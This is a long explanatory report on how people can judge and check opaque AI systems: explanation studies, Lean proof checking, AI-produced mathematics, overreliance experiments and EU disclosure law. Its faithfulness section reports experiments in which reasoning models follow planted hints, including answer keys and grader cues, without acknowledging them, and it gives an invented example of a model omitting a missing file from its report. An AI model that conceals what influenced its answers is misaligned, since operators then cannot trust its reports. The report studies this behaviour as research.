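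Explanations may help more when readers can check them. In Gor and colleagues' trivia tournament, explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped players abandon wrong answers 12% more often. The players knew the subject and had the question in front of them. Coherent reasoning was a sign that an AI's answer was correct, but even these players put more trust in explanations that contained quotations or superficially resembled the question.

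### Testing whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Someone who suspects that a hiring assistant favours men needs to know what influenced its advice, unlike an accountant who is only checking a tax rule that a chatbot cited. A good test is to introduce an influence deliberately and see whether the model mentions it in its explanation.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published a well-known test of this kind in 2025. The method, which Young later repeated, has four steps. The researchers ask a reasoning model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, which might be B. They ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model now answers D, they count it as influenced by the hint. They then check whether its written reasoning acknowledges the hint. The result is

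faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers.

If a hint changes 30 answers out of 100 and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 12 of those 30, the rate is 40%. The 70 unchanged answers do not count.

Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint it had used in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was typically longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length was not a sign of candour. Both models are now well behind the leading ones, so these rates are best read as historical results.

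Young's 2026 version of the test covered 12 models whose weights are public. It used 498 questions and counted 10,276 influenced answers, of which 69.7% acknowledged the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and bigger models were not consistently better. It also depended on the hint:

| Hint | Influenced answers that acknowledged it |
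|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's hidden data include an answer key | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the earlier figure for a model of the same name, but these figures do not establish that models became more candid after 2025. Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made models more likely to mention them, and the model itself may have changed. The results also depended on the scoring method. Young mainly used another language model to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. A second procedure, which began by searching for telltale phrases, gave 82.6% overall, and for one model the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. *Chain-of-Thought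 Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (August 2026), which is newer than *Lie to Me*, reports in its title that the way a cue reaches the model affects faithfulness.

A model with a perfect score would report every planted hint, but it might still leave out other influences, such as the wording of a question or an applicant's name. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one, because it shows that the written reasoning can omit something that changed the answer.

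Most operators read only the final answer, which reveals less than the reasoning. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint, and searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words related to it.

| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
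| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

About two-thirds of the answers gave no sign of the hint. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, none of the 819 answers contained a word related to the hint, although 93% of the reasoning texts did. These counts are rough, because words such as "source" and "pattern" can appear for other reasons, and a model can refer to a hint without using any of the listed words. The omissions also don't show that the models were hiding anything, since an answer is a short summary that leaves out most of the reasoning. Young suggests that the omissions result from training that rewards correct answers regardless of what they disclose.

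Whatever the cause, such omissions could mislead an operator who has supplied the hint. For example, a doctor might describe a patient to a chatbot and add that a senior colleague suspects pneumonia. The chatbot then diagnoses pneumonia, citing the fever and the cough. If the colleague's opinion swayed the answer, the chatbot is repeating that opinion while appearing to confirm it independently. Gor and colleagues' results suggest that people are vulnerable to this. When one AI teammate repeated the players' wrong answer and the right answer was also available, players failed to switch to the right answer 64.5% of the time.

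An explanation can omit what a model did as well as why. Suppose an operator asks a model to add up a year's invoices, but one file is missing. If the model gives a total without mentioning the gap, the operator may rely on an incomplete figure. Unlike a hidden influence, a missing file can be discovered without seeing the model's reasoning, but only if the operator checks the work.

### Looking inside the model

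Developers can check a model's written reasoning by examining the numbers the model computes as it writes. One technique is the probe, a small classifier that predicts something from those numbers. Researchers might run a model on thousands of questions, record its internal numbers a fifth of the way through the reasoning, and train a probe to predict the final answer. If the probe also predicts the answers to new questions accurately, the remaining four-fifths of the reasoning probably did little to determine them.

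*Why Models Know But Don't Say* describes a study by Boppana and colleagues (2026), who used probes and found that models often commit to an answer early and then go on producing reasoning that plays little part in it, which the researchers call "reasoning theater". The paper also describes work by Ye and colleagues (2026), who found that text after the first 70% to 85% of a chain of thought had less and less influence on the answer. An operator who reads the last few steps to see what decided the answer may therefore be reading the least relevant part.

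These findings are useful but fall far short of a full account of how a model reaches an answer. A probe detects only what its makers chose to train it to detect. A developer could train one to detect whether a hiring model's internal numbers encode an applicant's sex, but would first have to suspect a problem, just as the reader of the invented table of résumé terms had to suspect "softball". A probe can also detect information that the model has but doesn't use. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the numbers and see whether the answer changes. By contrast, Caruana and colleagues' graphs showed everything their pneumonia model did, including errors nobody had thought to look for.

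Little of this reaches operators. Probing requires access to a model's internal numbers, which companies that sell only the model's answers do not provide. A hospital could probe a model with public weights, but it would need specialists to do it. Steyvers and colleagues observe that chatbots don't usually show even the probability of an answer, which suggests that ordinary users are far from seeing anything more elaborate.

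It is also unclear how much operators would gain from seeing a probe's output. Mishra and colleagues' participants treated agreement between two verdicts as evidence when it was not. Operators might misread a probe's output just as easily unless they were told how it had related to accuracy in tests. Developers could make better use of it to find faults before release, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did with their coefficients.

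### Judging one recommendation without a right answer

People can use a computer to check some answers, such as formal proofs, without trusting whatever produced them, but many recommendations have no correct answer to check against. In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) propose a way to assess such recommendations from large language models (LLMs) one at a time. They ask how far the circumstances can change before a recommendation stops being well supported, and call this range its epistemic warrant.

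Researchers cannot observe warrant directly, so they estimate it by questioning the model repeatedly. Suppose a chatbot recommends a laptop over a tablet for college students. Software then runs four sets of tests, and the first set in which the recommendation reverses determines its category.

| Test | Example | Category if the recommendation reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question ten times | The same words | No warrant |
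| Rephrase it without changing the decision | Swap the order of laptop and tablet | No warrant |
| Narrow it | Engineering students | Conditional warrant |
| Broaden or shift it | High-school students | Basic warrant |

A recommendation that never reverses is strongly warranted. Vardi and Sedoc call this result a reliance certificate. The certificate requires no access to the model's internal numbers and does not depend on the model's explanation of itself.

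The certificate seems to measure something beyond the model's stated confidence. In one test, models chose between selling 100 tickets for a venue with 100 seats and 750 tickets for a venue with 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 mini both said they were 100% confident, but their choices reversed when the software repeated or rephrased the question. Of 100 recommendations by GPT-5.6 Sol, 25 had no warrant and 36 had strong warrant. For the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, 81 had no warrant and 15 had strong warrant.

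Vardi and Sedoc could not score the certificates against correct answers, so they tested them in two other ways. First, they gave six models 40 questions that experts had already sorted into the four categories. The certificates matched the experts' categories 30% to 60% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25% by chance. Second, they asked people the 100 original questions. People tended to agree with each other more on questions where models had stronger warrant, and this relationship was significant for six of seven models.

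Neither result shows that a recommendation with strong warrant is a good one. A hiring model that consistently marks down graduates of women's colleges could recommend the same man under every rephrasing, and its recommendation would then receive a strong certificate. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could pass all the tests. Agreement among people isn't a safeguard either, since many people may share the model's bias.

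The rule is also strict, because a single reversal decides the category. Each recommendation goes through about 14 tests in the first two sets. If each test had an independent 5% chance of producing a reversal, about half of all recommendations would get no warrant. That may be too strict for a model that gives the same answer 95% of the time. However, the certificate records how many tests reversed the recommendation, so an operator could tell one reversal from ten.

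The certificate may be most useful for identifying which circumstances matter. If a laptop recommendation reverses for art students, an adviser knows to ask what the student is studying, which is easy to find out. A general explanation of why laptops are better might never have prompted that question. Vardi and Sedoc have not yet tested whether people make better decisions with a certificate. Such a test would have to use decisions that someone can eventually score, even though the certificate is meant mainly for decisions that nobody can score.

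## Proofs from a model nobody can inspect

A mathematical proof is either right or wrong, and anyone with enough time and skill can check it without knowing how its author thought of it. But time and skill are scarce, and *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics that arises because no researcher can personally check every result. Language models have made this worse by writing proofs faster than people can read them. One response is to have a different kind of computer program check the proofs.

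### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. The author writes a statement, then a series of commands called tactics. Each tactic simplifies what remains to be proved, until nothing is left.

OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems*, about an early system that wrote Lean proofs, includes an example from a school competition. The task is to prove that *x* − *p* = 2 − 2*p*, given that *x* is less than 2 and |*x* − 2| = *p*.

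1. The author claims that |*x* − 2| = −(*x* − 2). Lean requires a proof that *x* − 2 is negative, which follows from *x* being less than 2.
2. The author replaces |*x* − 2| with *p*, which the problem allows, and gets *p* = −(*x* − 2).
3. The conclusion follows by simple algebra, which a tactic carries out.

If the author got the sign wrong in the first step and claimed that |*x* − 2| = *x* − 2, the same algebra would lead to *x* − *p* = 2. That is false, because if *x* is 1, *p* is 1 and *x* − *p* is 0. A tired reader might miss the mistake. Lean would reject the first step, because the claim holds only if *x* is at least 2, which the author can't prove.

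Neither the tactics nor the model that chooses them has to be reliable. The tactics produce a detailed proof, and a small part of Lean called the kernel checks every step against the rules of logic. A proof from a model that nobody understands therefore gets the same check as one from a careful student.

### What people still have to trust

The kernel could have a bug. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, points out in *Lean* (2026) that the kernel is small and that other programs can check exported proofs independently. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Lean has had bugs. But programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

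These precautions mattered in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof has about 17 million lines of Lean code, too many for anyone to read. A day later, two organisations that support Lean and its library of mathematics certified it as correct. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they used several independent checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. They also worked from an inert copy so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

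An author can also make Lean accept a gap by writing "sorry" in place of a proof, which lets through that step and everything built on it. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that the native_decide tactic uses the compiler for part of the checking, which adds to the code that people have to trust. Both are easy to find by searching the code.

It is harder to tell whether the formal statement means what its author says. Suppose someone types in the competition problem and accidentally adds the assumption that *x* is greater than 3. No number is both below 2 and above 3, so Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion, including *x* − *p* = 2. The resulting theorem is true but useless, and only someone who reads the statement will notice. Fortunately, the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

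Even when a statement is correct, the accompanying paper may argue something else. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, in a paper accompanied by Lean code. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the code does not match the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Readers therefore can't assume that Lean has checked the paper's argument.

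An announcement can also overstate what a theorem proves. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists. After the Lean code came out, Peter Woit of Columbia University argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the proof establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem excludes unless the author also proves further properties. Woit objects to the announcement, which Lean can't check.

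### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation in which the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI did not disclose the model's name or publish its prompts, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

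Some of the manuscripts came with Lean code. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing the repository, reports that about 42% of the main results had such code. OpenAI warned that results without code might contain errors.

The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which cites Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims.

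Neither outlet reports whether the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. The faulty argument probably had none, because Lean would have rejected a faithful translation of it, just as it would reject the wrong sign in the competition problem. There may also have been code for a different argument, as with Navier–Stokes. In either case, the withdrawals are not evidence against Lean.

The same opaque model wrote all the manuscripts, but mathematicians have very different grounds for relying on those with code and those without. They can check a result with code by running the checker and reading the statement, but without code somebody has to follow the whole argument, which may be badly written. Infobae reports that Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, described a colleague who could not understand one of the papers. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology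 expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, possibly serious ones, in some of the proofs that Lean has not checked.

The overall share with code is also a poor guide to any one field. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 number theory manuscripts and found seven that seemed relevant and only one that Lean had verified.

OpenAI had been more careful in August, when it released ten results, each with a Lean certificate, according to the announcement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. noze reports that the ten main files contain neither "sorry" nor native_decide. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that in October, too, OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

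### Where the seeds came from

Some answers are easy enough to check without a proof assistant. One such answer concerns elliptic curves, mathematical objects that help protect web connections. In 2000, the US standards agency adopted several curves, each with a parameter computed from a starting number called a seed. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from, and some people suspected it had chosen them to produce curves with a secret weakness.

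In 2023, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered $12,288 for the answer, or triple that if the winner gave it to charity. His *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* repeats a rumour that the seeds were hashes of English sentences, which means they were produced by a function that turns text into a scrambled number.

On 16 October 2026, Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had found a different origin for the seeds in under half an hour. They came from lrand48, an ordinary random number generator that someone had started from the computer's clock. Each candidate seed was 20 bytes of the generator's output, and the NSA used the first candidate that gave a valid curve. For P-256, one of the most widely used curves, that was candidate 1,842 from a run started on 16 August 1997, according to News.at's *P-256 und die NSA*.

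A person can check this by starting the generator at the stated time and comparing candidate 1,842 with the published seed. All 160 bits match. Valsorda, an outsider, reproduced the result without needing to know how the model had found it.

A match by luck is practically impossible. Starting a generator at every second in ten years and taking 10,000 candidates each time gives about 3 trillion numbers. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026), the model tried 34 variants of such generators, which would give about 100 trillion numbers in total. There are about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible 160-bit seeds, so the chance that any of these numbers would match a given seed is about one in 10³⁴.

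This settles where the seeds came from. It makes a secret weakness less likely but doesn't rule one out, because someone could in principle have started the generator at many different times and kept a result that suited them. As with a Lean proof, people have to distinguish what they have checked from what they would like to conclude. Anthropic also could not explain the seed of another curve, B-163, or how the NSA chose certain other numbers the curves need.

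### The cost of checking

Checking the P-256 seed takes far less work than finding its origin did. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) use this kind of difference to explain when people rely on AI too much. They argue that overreliance isn't inevitable, because people weigh the effort of doing a task themselves, or of checking the AI's answer, against the ease of accepting it. An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile.

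Suppose an AI gives the right answer for 80% of mazes, and a right answer is worth 100p to the user. The user can always solve a maze alone, with effort worth *s* pence. Checking the AI's explanation costs *c* pence and always reveals whether its answer is right. If the answer is wrong, the user then solves the maze. On average, accepting the AI's answer unchecked is worth 80p, solving the maze alone is worth 100 − *s* pence, and checking is worth 100 − *c* − 0.2*s* pence.

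| Situation | Accept | Solve alone | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze (*s* = 5, *c* = 5) | 80p | 95p | 94p |
| Hard maze, clear explanation (*s* = 30, *c* = 5) | 80p | 70p | 89p |
| Hard maze, confusing explanation (*s* = 30, *c* = 25) | 80p | 70p | 69p |
| The same, with a right answer worth 200p | 160p | 170p | 169p |

The explanation doesn't help with the easy maze, which the user can solve just as quickly without it. With the hard maze, checking the AI's suggestion is the best choice if the explanation is clear, but the user is better off accepting the suggestion unchecked if the explanation is confusing. Doubling the reward makes it worth solving the maze alone.

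Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five studies, in which a total of 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. The numbers in the table add up to more than 731, so some people apparently counted in more than one study.

| Study | Participants | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Difficulty of the maze | Explanations made no difference to overreliance in easy mazes but reduced it in harder ones |
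| 2 | 340 | Difficulty of the explanation | Overreliance fell more when explanations were easier to follow |
| 3 | 286 | Difficulty of the explanation | The same |
| 4 | 114 | Payment for a right answer | Overreliance fell as the payment rose |
| 5 | 76 | Difficulty of both | People put a higher money value on explanations that were easier to follow, and on explanations of harder mazes |

The account also fits much of what was found in studies that didn't use mazes. In Lebovitz and colleagues' study, the lung radiologists could easily check each circled spot and did so, while the breast radiologists were hurried and mostly didn't check. Most of Kim and colleagues' participants never opened the links that could have helped them correct a chatbot's wrong answer.

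The account can also be stretched to fit results that seem to contradict it. Skitka's students had the gauges in front of them, yet they often followed the aid's wrong advice. Checking the gauges may have taken too much effort during a busy task, but anyone can propose some hidden effort after seeing the result. The account is testable only if researchers vary or measure the effort, as the maze studies did.

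Designers could also force people to think, for example by making them wait before they see an explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such measures reduced overreliance but also made people follow correct advice less often. Participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, so a company that picked the design users said they trusted most might well choose badly.

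### Explanations that let people verify an answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes the stronger claim that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. If an AI says that a maze has a way out and highlights a path, the user can check the answer by tracing the path. Without the highlighted path, the user has to trust the AI, ignore it or solve the maze themselves.

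The path to the exit is just as useful however the AI found it. Fok and Weld therefore consider an explanation's faithfulness to the AI's reasoning largely irrelevant to the decision. This answers Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations well when the user can check the result directly, but not when someone wants to find faults in the model, a purpose Fok and Weld deliberately leave aside.

They compare the path to the solution of a puzzle in which the player must colour dots with three colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. A puzzle with 100 dots and 300 lines has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible colourings, but a player can check any one of them by looking at each line once. An AI that is often wrong can still be useful for such a task, because the user can quickly discard its bad answers.

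Some checks work in only one direction. If the highlighted path goes through a wall, the user knows that the path is wrong, but the maze may still have an exit. Similarly, a theorem in one of OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts could still be true.

To support their claim, Fok and Weld listed 29 results from published studies and asked whether each explanation allowed verification. They also asked whether people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone, which they call complementary performance. All five explanations that allowed verification led to complementary performance. Of the other 24, 21 did not. The remaining three did, but people did just as well with only the AI's answers and confidence scores.

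The split is very clean, but the way the explanations were classified may have made it cleaner. Fok and Weld classified them after the studies' results were published, so knowing that an explanation had worked could have made it look more verifiable. Four of the five successes also involved answering questions, and the fifth involved mazes. Several of the failures involved predicting who would commit another crime, a task that differs from these in more than whether explanations can be verified. A stronger test would have one group classify explanations in advance and another run the experiments.

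### Checking a hiring tool or a diagnosis

A hiring tool's recommendations come with no proof that a recruiter can check. Suppose a tool recommends five of 100 applicants, the company hires them, and four do well. The tool appears to be right 80% of the time, but if 76 of the other 95 applicants would also have done well, the company could have expected the same result from picking five at random. The company never observes how those 95 would have performed, and no explanation of the ranking can supply that information.

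Recruiters can still verify some of a tool's output, such as whether an applicant has the required licence. A company could also hire a few low-ranked applicants to see how they do, but that would be expensive, and the results would arrive too late for the current decision. Recruiters also have little to gain from careful checking if nobody learns about the good applicants they turned down. On Vasconcelos and colleagues' account, recruiters would often have reason to accept or ignore the list, and a longer explanation would do little to change that.

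Doctors usually get better evidence, but often too late. A biopsy or the course of an illness may reveal the right diagnosis after treatment has begun, and the treatment may have changed the outcome, as intensive care did for pneumonia patients with asthma. Until then, an explanation helps only if it points to something the doctor can check. The lung radiologists could check a circled spot on a CT scan, but Jabbour and colleagues' heat maps marked part of an X-ray without showing whether the patient had pneumonia.

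Doctors can sometimes get an earlier answer by ordering another test. Whether the test is worthwhile depends partly on how often the tool is wrong for similar patients, which a hospital can estimate by collecting diagnoses that arrive later. A test that makes sense when one prediction in four is wrong may do more harm than good when only one in 50 is.

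## What the law makes makers and operators of opaque systems disclose

Companies often hold evidence that would help people judge an opaque system, such as test results, every applicant's score and the model itself. Laws can make them share it, but a recruiter, a rejected applicant and a regulator need different parts of it.

### What makers must tell the organisations that use their systems

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Its main duties for "high-risk" AI cover systems that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and AI in many medical devices. The Act calls a system's maker the "provider" and the organisation that uses it, such as an employer or a hospital, the "deployer". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the Act's term "operator" covers both, as well as importers and distributors.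 Here, "operator" keeps its narrower meaning.

Article 13 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Makers must also supply instructions. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these must state the system's purpose, the accuracy found in the maker's tests, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. They must also describe foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and, "when appropriate", the system's training data and how well it performs for particular groups.

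Nothing in this list requires a maker to publish the model or build an interpretable one. Makers have to describe a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable".

Most of this information would help the person choosing a system more than the operator using it. In a study by Erlei and colleagues, accuracy scores helped some participants choose between AI systems, but such scores don't show a recruiter which recommendations are wrong. A warning that a diagnostic tool performs badly on blurred scans would be more useful to an operator, because it identifies particular cases to doubt.

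The figures are also only as reliable as the maker's tests. Under a rule like Article 13, Epic could in good faith have included its own overly favorable AUC for the first sepsis alarm in the instructions. Its customers would still have needed someone to repeat the test with a better definition of sepsis.

### What the Act expects of human oversight

Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people a deployer assigns to oversee a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. The system must enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

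*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes this last requirement as an attempt to "de-bias" human oversight. The experiments give little reason to expect awareness alone to do that. The students in Skitka's experiment often followed wrong advice despite a warning that their aid could fail. In Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, a warning about discrimination had no clear effect, though participants relied little on the AI anyway.

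A deployer could instead measure overreliance directly by mixing in cases whose answers it already knows, including some where the system's recommendation is wrong. It could then count how many errors its staff catch and how many correct recommendations they reject. Both counts matter because staff who can overrule a system won't necessarily use that power well, as Tapestry's allocators showed.

Article 14 also does little against a bias like the one in Amazon's tool if overseers look at only one case at a time. But its duty to enable monitoring for anomalies is broad enough to cover a monthly comparison of results for all applicants. An employer that assigned this comparison to an analyst would have a much better chance of finding such a bias than one that told every recruiter to be careful.

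The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule has exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. If each checker missed 20% of false matches and their mistakes were independent, 4% would get past both. But if both missed the same matches because they trusted the same confident output, 20% would still get through.

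### What applies in December 2026

Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them, citing delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. One of those standards, on transparency and human oversight, was still in development when Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), revised its guide to oversight in December 2025.

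| Duty | Who must act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff's understanding of AI (Article 4) | Makers and deployers | Applies |
| Tell people when they are dealing with an AI system (Article 50) | Mainly makers | Applies |
| Supply instructions and performance figures (Article 13) | Makers | Postponed |
| Design for human oversight (Article 14) | Makers | Postponed |
| Explain individual decisions (Article 86) | Deployers | Not expressly postponed, but effect uncertain |

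The postponed duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include those for recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in medical devices and other regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a lawyers' summary, notes that these dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready.

Even the staff training duty already in force became weaker in July. Article 4 of the EU AI Act originally required makers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff, but now they only have to take measures that support it.

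Some systems, such as a hiring tool already on the market on 2 December 2027, will be exempt until their makers significantly change the design. The amending law's explanatory text says that the exemption covers the type and model, so a maker can keep selling new copies of an unchanged tool. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Many makers change their software often, so it may come under the Act fairly soon, but the exemption gives them a reason to delay redesigns that would improve it.

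### The right to an explanation when a person made the decision

Article 86 is the part of the Act that most directly concerns the person being judged. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people can ask a deployer to explain a decision it based on an AI system's output if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. This right covers most of the systems listed in Annex III. The deployer must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

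Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the right it grants. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, interprets this to mean that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, takes precedence. The GDPR's right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, while Article 86 also covers decisions that a recruiter or loan officer made after considering the system's advice.

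Whether a decision counts as automated under the GDPR depends partly on how much the operator relies on the system. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it. A person whose bank almost always follows the score has a stronger claim under the GDPR than one whose bank treats it as a minor consideration.

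Deployers may struggle to describe accurately how much the AI influenced a decision. In Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment, biased advice could sway even people who said it was unimportant to them. An employer could therefore sincerely but wrongly tell an applicant that its recruiter had barely considered the AI's ranking. Records of what recruiters chose with and without the ranking would be better evidence than their own accounts.

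Neither Article 86 nor the amending law makes clear whether anyone can use the article yet. The amending law postponed only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on its wording it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are postponed. The exemption for existing systems raises another doubt, because read literally it covers every system on the market before December 2027. The amending law also postponed deployers' duty to tell people when a high-risk system makes or supports decisions about them, so many applicants would not know that they had anything to ask about.

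### A refused phone contract

The GDPR's right is already in force, and the EU Court of Justice explained in February 2025 what it requires. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The country's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", and Dun & Bradstreet went to court, claiming a trade secret.

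According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had not told CK enough. The company had given her a score and said that certain social and demographic data about her had equal weight. The ruling became final, but Vienna's city council, which had to enforce it, decided that the company had already done its duty, and CK went to court again. There were also clear signs that the information she had received was false, because it showed that she had very good credit when the assessment had found that she couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month.

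The Vienna court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's answer included the formula, CK's value for each factor, and the ranges within which different people received the same value. The company would also have to supply a list of scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the information.

The Court of Justice held that a person subject to an automated decision has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A complex formula doesn't meet that standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step, because most people couldn't use either to understand or contest the decision. A company can't refuse to explain just because its system is complicated. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far the result would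 have changed if their personal data had been different.

An invented score shows what such an explanation might achieve. Suppose a lender requires 150 points and an applicant has 130.

| Applicant's data | Rule | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 2 points per year of age | 60 |
| Two years at her address | 15 points per year | 30 |
| Postcode in group B | 40 points, or 100 in group A | 40 |

The applicant would have passed if she had been 40, had lived at her address for four years, or had lived in a group A postcode. She can understand this explanation and point out a mistake, such as if she has actually lived there for five years. The lender could produce the same kind of explanation for a neural network by changing one input at a time and rerunning the model, without anyone needing to understand the model's internal numbers.

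But the lender chooses which changes to report. If it mentioned only her time at the address, the explanation would be true but would omit the postcode, which lowered her score the most. The Court's ruling limits this choice, since people must be able to understand which of their data the company used. Even a complete list of changes wouldn't show whether group B postcodes are mostly home to an ethnic minority, or how often the lender rejects people there who would have repaid, and someone would have to compare applicants to find out.

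The words "actually applied" also address Rudin's objection that an explanation may not match the model, but only if someone checks. CK could hardly have done so alone, but the Court's ruling on trade secrets helps. A company that considers information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person being judged may see. An authority that has the formula can at least test whether the explanation is true, even if that person never sees the formula. The Court also held that the GDPR rules out an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

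The ruling does little for an operator. The employee who turned CK away might have found the explanation useful, but the right to it belongs to CK, and it applies only after she asks. The Court also left her dispute for the Austrian court to decide, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

### Suing without reading the model

In *Mobley v. Workday*, rejected applicants are challenging a hiring system based on its results. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in a federal court in California in February 2023. He says that employers using its platform rejected him more than 100 times. Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* reports that one rejection arrived at about 1:30 on a weekend morning, which made him suspect that no person had read his application. The time suggests automation but not discrimination,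 since a simple rule rejecting everyone without a required licence could also send rejections at night.

His central claim is disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it. Suppose a tool passes 2,000 of 10,000 younger applicants and 500 of 5,000 older ones. The pass rates are 20% and 10%, so older applicants pass half as often. Under a common rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below four-fifths is a sign of possible discrimination. Anyone with the applicants' ages and results can calculate this ratio without seeing the tool's code.

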